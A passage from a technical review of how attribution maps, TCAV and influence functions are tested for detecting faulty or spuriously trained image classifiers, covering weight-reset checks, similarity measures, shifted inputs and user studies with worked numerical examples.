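Researchers still use the test, but its critics have changed how they run it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, still lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading version but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers instead of starting at the top.

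The choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested the SplitLRP method. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after the reset was about 1.00, which suggests that the maps don't depend on those layers' weights. The SSIM was about 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own would suggest a considerable change.

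*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, shows that a partial failure is hard to interpret. The next table gives the rank correlation with the original map, averaged over 40 images.

| Layers reset | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Binder and colleagues' argument fits the figures better than the study's conclusion that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. The first two steps left most of the network intact, and SmoothGrad averages away the noise that makes plain gradient maps change. When the experimenters reset four more blocks, the SmoothGrad figure fell to 0.32, which would not have happened if the map depended only on the image. SmoothGrad's failure to respond to the output layer is still a problem for anyone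 who wants to know why the network chose one disease over another.

The case against using Guided Backpropagation to explain the chosen class remains strong, because it rests on the reset experiments, on maps that barely differ between classes, and on proofs for simple networks. Even Zheng and colleagues, who view such maps more favourably, treat them as pictures of the input information the network uses, not as scores. The finer rankings among methods that respond to resets have much less support.

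A developer whose weights really have been reset needs a map that looks wrong even if she has never seen the original. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), another study of plant disease, Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform once the output layer and final stage were random. She could notice that, whereas a Guided Backpropagation map would probably still show a clear leaf. She could also notice the wrong labels, which participants in the 2020 user study relied on.

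### Clothing shown to a digit classifier

For shifted inputs, Adebayo and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes on a black background. They computed attribution maps for these pictures from a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST and from three others, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet classifier was a VGG-16, and the other three had the architecture of the small bird-and-dog network.

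The table lists SSIM first and rank correlation second, averaged over 190 examples.

| Method | Digit classifier | Bird-and-dog classifier | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.46 / −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.49 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.50 / −0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
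| Kernel SHAP | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.72 / 0.07 | 0.38 / −0.05 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.03 |

Most of the maps looked moderately or very similar, while most of the rank correlations were close to zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection may mislead a developer. For 12 of the 15 methods they tested, SSIM was lowest for the ImageNet classifier, which doesn't support their claim that the visual similarity was particularly clear for that classifier.

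### Maps that look alike and rank pixels differently

A strip of ten pixels shows how both results can be true. Eight pixels are nearly black in both maps, and two are bright.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Second map | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

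Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between each pixel's two ranks. The eight dark pixels are in reverse order, and their squared differences add up to 168. The bright pixels keep their ranks. The correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 168}{10 \times 99} \approx -0.02$$

The same two strips have an SSIM of 0.99 when treated as a single window with values from 0 to 1. A person would see two bright pixels in the same place and call the maps identical. SSIM is a better guide than rank correlation here to whether someone would notice the fault, because rank correlation gives the order of the dark pixels, which a person can't see, as much weight as the order of the bright ones.

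Comparing only the brightest pixels would be better still. The top two are the same in both strips, but the brightest pixels can differ even when a general similarity score is high. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which builds maps into a medical image classifier, reset all of its network's weights. The maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but their rank correlation turned negative, and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9 per cent, when chance alone would give 10. The cosine stayed high because the maps were smooth and positive everywhere.

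The signs of the attribution scores probably explain many of the near-zero correlations in the clothing test. Squaring a map keeps the order of its absolute scores, so SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared would have had the same rank correlation if Adebayo and colleagues had ranked SmoothGrad's pixels by absolute score. But the correlations were 0.00 and 0.37 for the digit classifier, and 0.01 and 0.43 for the bird-and-dog classifier, so the SmoothGrad rankings must have included signs. The two classifiers' maps partly matched the clothing classifier's in which pixels mattered, but not in whether those pixels counted for or against a class, which a reader who sees only absolute scores would miss.

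### How far the clothing test resembles a real shift

The test applies different classifiers to the same picture. A hospital faces the opposite situation when its X-rays change but its classifier doesn't, perhaps because a new scanner produces darker images. The experimenters could have gradually degraded the clothing pictures and tracked how one classifier's attribution maps changed. Adebayo and colleagues list a preprocessing mismatch among the test-time defects but report no main result for it.

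Fashion-MNIST also makes similar maps more likely. Each picture contains one object on black, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies, and maps from methods that multiply by the input will tend to show the object whatever the classifier. The test also lacks a baseline from two sound classifiers with different starting weights, as did the comparison of spurious and normal models. Finally, people can easily see that a shoe doesn't belong in a digit classifier, but they may not be able to see a change of scanner.

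### Recent work with changed inputs

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It added increasing noise to photographs and drew Grad-CAM maps from a classifier designed to resist noise. Most maps stayed on the main object at noise levels of 0.05 to 0.10 and moved visibly at 0.15 and above. This suggests that strong image degradation can change a map, though the evidence is a handful of photographs chosen because their objects were easy to follow.

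An attribution map that changes under harmless noise would be an unreliable warning sign. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tests maps from a detector of AI-generated pictures. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.03 reordered the pixel rankings almost arbitrarily for three gradient-based methods. The study also notes that a constant map is perfectly stable, so stability alone does not make a map useful. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) adds that two pictures that look alike to a person may not be alike to the classifier, so a changed map may correctly reflect a change in how the classifier processes the picture.

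Some researchers try to keep maps steady when the input changes. *AR2* (2025) retrains classifiers so that their activation maps for clean and corrupted pictures agree, which is meant to make the classifiers more robust. If this works, an unchanged map is a sign that the classifier is robust, but a developer can't tell it from the unchanged map of a method that ignores the classifier. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that methods that explain predictions by selecting a small set of image patches perform poorly on shifted data, and proposed using the classifier's uncertainty to improve the selection. Even with a better map, a person may not be able to recognise the shift.

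*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to testing the problem a developer actually faces. Its classifiers made errors on leaf photographs from other collections, and the researchers suspected that the classifiers were relying on the image borders. They compared Grad-CAM maps for six correct and six incorrect predictions, scoring attention to the border on a scale where a uniform map would score 1. The average was 0.875 for the correct predictions and 0.765 for the incorrect ones, the opposite of what they had expected, and the difference was not significant ($p = 0.462$). They conclude that Grad-CAM is not reliable for diagnosing such shifts with fewer than 20 examples. Twelve maps could have revealed only a large difference, and the researchers tested only one suspected cause, so the maps may have contained some other sign of the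 shift.

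## What people conclude from the maps

Similarity scores measure how much two maps differ, but a developer still has to notice that something is wrong with a map and decide what to do about it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 54 people in 2020 and 200 people in 2022. Participants readily rejected classifiers that made obvious mistakes, but were mostly undecided about classifiers that relied on a spurious signal. In experiments with more direct questions, maps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that relied on snow, but helped little or not at all in several other tasks.

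### Fifty-four testers of a dog-breed classifier

For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited participants through a university mailing list. More than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant played the role of a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dogs at a time, each with the classifier's predicted breed and an attribution map. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Participants rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and chose a reason from a list of four or wrote their own.

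The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished ten breeds, and the experimenters tested it in five conditions:

- The normal classifier had no planted defect.
- The spurious classifier learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The test pictures had the same backgrounds.
- The mislabelled classifier learned from randomised labels. Here the experimenters randomised all the training labels, not one in ten as in their comparison of maps.
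- The reset classifier had random weights in its last layer.
- In the out-of-distribution condition, the normal classifier received breeds that it had never learned.

The table gives the median rating and then the mean, where the paper reports one.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 / 3.88 | 4 / 3.77 | 3 / 2.81 |
| Spurious | 2 / 2.35 | 2 / 1.98 | 3 / 3.05 |
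| Mislabelled | 1 / not given | 2 / 1.31 | 1 / 1.94 |

The last row contains an error. It gives SmoothGrad a mean of 1.31 and a median of 2, but a median of 2 means at least half the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean can't be below 1.5. The paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Either way, participants clearly rejected the mislabelled classifier. They also rejected the reset classifier and the one that received unfamiliar breeds.

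For the mislabelled and reset classifiers and for the unfamiliar breeds, participants mostly gave wrong predictions as their reason and seldom cited the maps. For the spurious classifier, a majority said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, whichever method had produced it. Some participants still recommended this classifier. For the normal classifier, 30 per cent of participants with gradient maps and 40 per cent with SmoothGrad maps said that the map highlighted what they expected.

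### When the predictions give the fault away

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on predictions and fail to identify defective classifiers from attribution maps. But in three of the four faulty conditions, participants hardly needed the maps to tell that the classifier was defective. A classifier trained on random labels for ten breeds is right about one time in ten, so the chance that it gets four dogs right is about one in 10,000. Resetting the last layer has a similar effect. When the dogs' breeds aren't among the ten the classifier can predict, every prediction is wrong. Participants had also seen a short guide to the breeds, which made errors easier to spot.

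A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues raised a related problem with the reasons participants gave. The reviewer thought the form allowed only one reason, so someone who noticed both a wrong breed and a strange map would probably have given the wrong breed as the reason. The reviewer suggested using only pictures that the classifier got right. The spurious condition probably came close to this, since its test pictures had the backgrounds that the classifier had learned to use, so it is the best test of the maps in this study.

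In that condition, two of the methods did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Participants who saw gradient maps rated the spurious classifier 1.5 points lower on average than the normal one, and those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 1.8 points lower. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated it about 0.2 points higher, and were unenthusiastic about both classifiers.

Every participant saw maps, even in the control condition, which used the normal classifier, so we can't tell how they would have rated the spurious classifier from its pictures and predictions alone. The pictures alone may have made them suspicious. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that animals pasted onto new backgrounds look artificial, which makes it easy for participants to suspect the background.

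The maps also had some influence on the ratings. If participants had reacted only to the odd pictures, the choice of attribution method should have made no difference. But compared with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the spurious classifier and raised the rating of the normal one. The experiment doesn't show how much the maps added to what participants could already see.

Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognise dog breeds, and might behave differently in a task they knew nothing about. The engineer with the knee X-rays probably can't tell whether a predicted arthritis grade is wrong, so she would have more reason to consult the maps. But she would also be less sure where a correct map should be bright, whereas anyone doing the dog task could see that a map was suspicious if it was bright on the canyon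 and dark on the beagle.

### Telling some participants about possible signals

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added the missing control group. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one group about potential spurious signals. Participants again rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores (which measure how far the output depends on a concept defined by examples), training images ranked by influence functions, or, as a control, only the predictions.

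The next table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks the results that the paper reports as statistically significant in tests comparing each explanation with the control group.

| Explanation | Not told: normal | Not told: spurious | Told: normal | Told: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

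Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for participants who had not been told about the signals, and that among participants who had been told, only TCAV users rejected the spurious classifier. This is correct if rejection means a median below 3.

Among participants who hadn't been warned, all three explanations still lowered the median for the spurious classifier from 4 to 3. Influence functions lowered the normal classifier's median by the same amount, so the participants who saw them may simply have become more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal classifier's median stayed at 4, which is modest evidence that these two explanations helped people tell the classifiers apart.

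TCAV's advantage among informed participants is also less clear than it looks. TCAV and SmoothGrad users both rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one. TCAV users rated both classifiers lower than SmoothGrad users did, which put the spurious one below the midpoint. That threshold may matter to someone who must approve or reject a single classifier, but the lower ratings aren't evidence that TCAV users were better at telling the two apart.

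The strangest result came from the informed control group, whose median was 4 for the spurious classifier and 3 for the normal one. These participants expected a spurious signal but saw only predictions, so they should have had no reason to prefer the faulty classifier unless it happened to make fewer visible errors. The difference could also be due to chance, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse. If 13 people in a group of 25 choose 4 and 12 choose 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person changes a 4 to a 3. Medians can also hide differences between groups. Among uninformed participants, the SmoothGrad and control groups both had a median of 4 for the normal classifier, yet the paper marks the SmoothGrad result as significant.

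Adebayo and colleagues apply their findings to practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 were very familiar with the field, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. More experienced people might have made better use of the explanations, although participants in the 2020 study, who were mostly experienced, were also undecided about the spurious classifier.

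### Whether a recommendation measures detection

To give the spurious classifier a low rating, a participant has to notice the fault, connect it with the classifier's reliability and consider it serious. A rating of 3 doesn't show which of these steps failed. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a classifier fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers decided not to use this question in their own experiment.

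The 2020 results show signs of the same problem. Among participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps of the spurious classifier, more than half said the map did not highlight what they expected. The median rating was 3, so at least half of the ratings were 3 or higher. These two groups must overlap, so some participants noticed an odd map and still did not reject the classifier. They may have thought that a dog-breed classifier can reasonably use the background, or that the map was at fault.

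A low rating is equally ambiguous, because some explanations may make people suspicious of every classifier. Let $h$ be the share of participants who reject the spurious classifier and $f$ the share who reject the normal one. A simple measure of detection is

$$D = h - f$$

Suppose that with one explanation, 60 per cent of people reject the spurious classifier and 55 per cent reject the normal one, so $D$ is 5 percentage points. With another explanation, 45 per cent reject the spurious classifier and 10 per cent reject the normal one, so $D$ is 35 points. The second explanation is much better for finding faults, even though fewer people reject the spurious classifier. We can't calculate $D$ from the published medians, but both user studies included a normal classifier and could have reported it.

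Even a high $D$ wouldn't show that participants had identified the right fault. Experimenters would have to ask participants to name the fault, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in their wolf experiment.

### Asking which features matter

Sixt and colleagues asked people to identify the features a classifier used, and included irrelevant features so that choosing one would count as an error. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but within a narrow range of positions a picture is equally likely to show either one. They planted a colour signal in this range by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also linked block shape to the clearer leg positions.

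They then changed one attribute at a time to check what the classifier had learned. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 per cent of predictions, colour 7.1 per cent and block shape 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction. A linear fit explained 75 per cent of the variation in the classifier's response to colour changes and less than 1 per cent for the background. So the correct answers were that legs, colour and shape mattered, but background and posture did not.

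Each of the 240 participants saw one of three explanations. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered so that the classifier's output changes. The third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. 192 participants remained after those who gave poor or confused answers were excluded. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly for each feature; guessing would give 50%.

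| Feature | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (used) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (used) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (used) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (not used) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (not used) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the plain grid was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour signal, which was hard to see in the grid, but also led more people to blame the background. The background colour changed slightly in the altered pictures, and 12 participants took this as evidence that the background mattered.

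The highlighted concepts did worse than guessing on every feature. They were not ordinary attribution maps, but people had to read them in much the same way. One participant complained that at least the whole animal was highlighted in every picture, when only the legs and spine should have been if leg position mattered. Colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting them can't show which of the two the classifier uses. Attribution maps have the same limitation. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to expose it, so the result is less informative about signals that have their own location in the image, such as a hospital tag.

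The written answers also show that many participants expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour signal. They saw some blue Stretchies and concluded that colour didn't matter. A developer could make the same mistake with a tag that changes only some predictions.

### Predicting the classifier's next answer

Another way to test understanding is to have people predict the classifier's label for a new picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with a classifier trained to tell huskies from wolves by the background. The 242 participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, attribution maps, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without maps. The classifier was wrong on half the pictures,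 so people who simply named the animal would have predicted its label correctly half the time.

One group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier. This group controlled for the possibility that any map would make people pay closer attention.

| Maps shown while learning | Correct predictions in the last round (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9 |
| Maps unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 |
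| Gradient times input | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 |
| Gradient | 73.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 |

Colin and colleagues summarise all three rounds by dividing each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps:

$$U_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ pictures with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ pictures without maps})}$$

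Grad-CAM's three ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which give an overall score of 1.34. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. The other methods were not significantly better, although most of their scores were also above 1.

This is good evidence that maps can help people understand a classifier with a spurious background. But the conditions were favourable, because the background is large and easy to describe, and participants saw many pictures where it conflicted with the animal. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the test pictures had the expected backgrounds, so there were no such conflicts. A developer whose test set contains the same spurious signal as the training set would face that harder task. Colin and colleagues also didn't test a sound classifier, so their experiment can't show how often the maps would lead people to wrongly suspect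 one.

The benefit depended on the task. In a test with leaves from two plant families, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped people predict when an ImageNet classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Snow and grass look different, so knowing the location is enough. The ears of the two foxes look much alike, so a map that highlights an ear doesn't show which detail matters.

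They also found that methods scoring well on a deletion test were no more useful to people than other methods, and perhaps less useful. A developer who chose a method by such a test would therefore have little reason to expect it to help her.

Earlier studies without a planted fault found small benefits or none:

- Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 64 people predict whether a network would recognise a cat or horse, and they were right 60.7 per cent of the time with maps and 55.1 per cent without.
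- Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked 150 crowd workers to guess a classifier's wrong labels and found that maps lowered their accuracy by roughly 10 per cent.
- Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that maps were no more effective than the nearest training images, and that on dog breeds they made people working with a classifier less accurate than the classifier alone.

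The difference that Alqaraawi and colleagues found was barely significant ($p = 0.045$) and amounted to less than one extra correct answer out of 14 questions.

New human experiments with a planted fault seem to be rare. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, presents the husky experiment again instead of a new one. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a study in which people learn to predict a classifier's output from explanations, with a control group that sees none. The study can show whether explanations help people make these predictions, but it has no planted fault, so it doesn't test whether explanations help people find one.

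### Trust in predictions with faulty maps

People may also keep trusting a prediction when its map is plainly wrong. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most participants saw a model's prediction first, and some also saw an Integrated Gradients map. The predictions all came from the same sound model, but some of the maps came from a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, and others were random blobs near the edge of the picture.

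| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and the sound model's map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the spurious model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's predictions helped people guess more accurately, but the quality of the maps made no significant difference to their accuracy or their trust in the model. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions. Some participants noticed the fault. One who saw random maps wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces, but followed its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right.

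That was a sensible decision in this experiment, since the predictions came from a sound model. The result therefore doesn't show whether faulty maps would warn people about a faulty model that also predicted poorly. Still, people gave random maps a fairly good rating, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask for opinions.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from three kinds of classifier. One had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, which uses pictures slightly altered to mislead the classifier. The third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal patterns. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the classification.

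| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

The students put more trust in the two classifiers that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. These classifiers withstand deliberate alterations much better, so the trust is not entirely misplaced, but the students didn't know which classifier had produced which map. Their comments suggest they preferred maps with less noise and a clearer outline of the object. A map of a dog in bamboo could have both qualities and still not show that the classifier relies on the bamboo.

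## Concept scores and training-example rankings under the same tests

An attribution map can only mark places in the image it explains. It has little to highlight if the planted signal is a blurred background, and nothing if the signal is a tag that is absent from the image, so some of the failures in the planted-signal tests may come from the map format. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues ran the same tests on two other kinds of explanation. TCAV scores how much a class depends on a concept that the tester defines by examples, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

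### A direction for each concept

Kim and other researchers introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in 2018. A tester who wants to know whether the hand classifier uses a hospital tag goes through four steps:

1. She collects images with a tag and a set of random images.
2. She runs both sets through the classifier and records the activations $h_l(x)$, the numbers that layer $l$ of the network produces for each image.
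3. She fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the tagged images.
4. For each image of a class $k$, she computes how the class score $f_k$ changes with a small step along that vector:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla_{h} f_k\big(h_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the images for which this derivative is positive. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, the first responding to printed letters and the second to the wrist. The tag's vector is then roughly $(1, 0)$. If the gradient of the pre-puberty score for some image is $(0.8, 0.3)$, the derivative along the vector is 0.8, which is positive, so the image counts towards the TCAV score. If 170 of 200 images count, the TCAV score is 0.85.

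*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector depends on which random images the tester draws. Adebayo and colleagues fitted each vector 100 times and tested the scores for statistical significance. For the hand task, they used the planted signals and six clinical concepts: three sets of finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm. A radiologist marked these regions on the X-rays.

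### When the tag is on the list and when it isn't

Adebayo and colleagues compared different models' concept scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the list of concepts included the planted signal, the test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the list held only the clinical concepts, the test found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the three signals, so a tester who hadn't thought to include tags would have had no warning that a model relied on them.

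In the two-number layer, the wrist's vector is $(0, 1)$, so the derivative for the image above is 0.3, whatever the first number in the gradient is. A normal model with a gradient of $(0, 0.5)$ also has a positive derivative along the wrist's vector. TCAV counts both images as positive, so the wrist's score is the same for a model that relies on the tag and one that doesn't. Because TCAV counts only signs, the score would stay the same even if the classifier used the wrist much less, as long as the derivatives stayed positive.

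The statistical evidence for this second result is weaker than the argument for it, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. If each sample held one score for each of the six clinical concepts, only a gap of at least 5/6 would have been significant at the 5 per cent level. Using the scores from all 100 repetitions would make the test far more sensitive, but repetitions on the same model aren't independent.

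Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than attribution maps, since the normal models' scores did not indicate reliance on the planted signals. This would be an advantage, because the maps often marked a tag that the classifier ignored. But their result for the false alarm measure is hard to interpret. The paper defines the measure as a comparison between a normal model and a spurious one, where high similarity is bad. They found no significant difference, which by that definition would count against TCAV. They presumably compared something else for concepts.

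ACE generates concepts for TCAV automatically, so the tester doesn't have to list them. It cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and uses each group as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation step would isolate their planted signals. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### TCAV on classifiers with a known target

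Later work gives more reason for caution even when the right concept is on the list. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 skin-lesion classifiers to detect one clinical feature each, such as visible blood vessels. For each classifier, they paired images with and without the feature so that the other measured features were nearly balanced. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the right concept had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from that of random vectors.

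It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers and failed for all four vision transformers, a newer type of network. The version in Captum, a public software library, passed for none of the three classifiers tested. Almost 96 per cent of Captum's scores were exactly 0 or 1.

Rahman and colleagues trace these extreme scores to the choice of layer. After the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the network only averages each grid over its $Z$ cells and applies a linear formula with weights $w_k$:

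$$f_k = w_k \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij} + b_k, \qquad \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_{ij}} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The gradient does not depend on the image, so the derivative along the concept vector is the same for every image, and either all images count toward the score or none do. A score of 1 means only that the angle between the gradient and the concept vector is below 90 degrees, which is much weaker evidence than it appears to be. If the angle is close to 90 degrees, a new draw of random images can change the score from 1 to 0. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise attributes much of the score's variance to the all-or-nothing count.

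TCAV also gave strong scores to a classifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest TCAV effect was 83 per cent of the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers. This is only one classifier, but the result weakens the claim that TCAV rarely raises false alarms. The 16 targets were clinical features rather than planted artefacts, and a tag with sharp letters may well be easier to detect.

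The concept examples can also mislead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear classifiers often separate concept images from others accurately while relying on features that accompany the concept. In an early version of their test, Rahman and colleagues meant to train a classifier on a bluish-white veil over the lesion, but their two groups of images differed much more in blood vessels than in the veil. TCAV still attributed the classifier's predictions to the veil, because its concept examples contained the same mixture.

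This mistake is easy to make with a planted tag. If every tagged X-ray in the training set shows a pre-puberty hand and the random images show hands of all ages, the vector may partly point towards young bones. A sound classifier would then get a high score for "tag". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the examples from one class, which removes the difference in age. In the hand task, every pre-puberty training image has the tag, so the tester would have to paste tags onto X-rays herself.

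### From a prediction back to the training images

Influence functions need no list of concepts. For a test image $x_t$ and a training image $x_i$, they estimate how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the training image pulls the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse of $H$, the matrix from the self-influence formula, gives an estimated change in the weights, and the gradient on the left converts that into a change in the test loss. A negative value means the training image helps. The self-influence used to find wrong labels is the absolute value of this quantity when the training and test images are the same.

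For deep networks these estimates can be inaccurate, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and computed the influence on that. In a linear model with two classes, the gradient of the loss is $(p - y)\,\varphi$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ is the label and $\varphi$ is the list of features that the model receives. The influence becomes

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -(p_t - y_t)(p_i - y_i)\;\varphi_t^{\top} H^{-1} \varphi_i$$

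A simple example uses two features, the tag and the bones, and ignores $H$. A tagged hand has features $(3, 1)$ and an untagged one $(0, 1)$. With a tagged test image, the dot product of the features is 10 for a tagged training image and 1 for an untagged one, so tagged images rank highest. With an untagged test image, the dot product is 1 either way, so the tag has no effect on this part of the formula.

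The 2020 study had already given an encouraging result for test images that contain the signal. For each of 50 images with a spurious background, Adebayo and colleagues examined the most influential 1 per cent of the training set, or 86 images. On average, 91 per cent of these training images also had the spurious background.

The figure is hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of spurious images in the whole training set. In the sky-and-bamboo data, every bird is against the sky and every dog is in bamboo. If "spurious" means having the same background as the test picture, half of the training images are spurious. A classifier that ignored the background and recognised birds perfectly could also get a high figure, since the images most similar to a bird would be other birds, which all have sky behind them.

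The 2022 study has a similar ambiguity. It measured the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image. For a pre-puberty X-ray, this is also the share of top-ranked images with the planted signal, because every pre-puberty training image has the signal and no other image does. The share was higher for spurious models than for normal ones with all three signals, including the blur, which both attribution maps and TCAV had missed.

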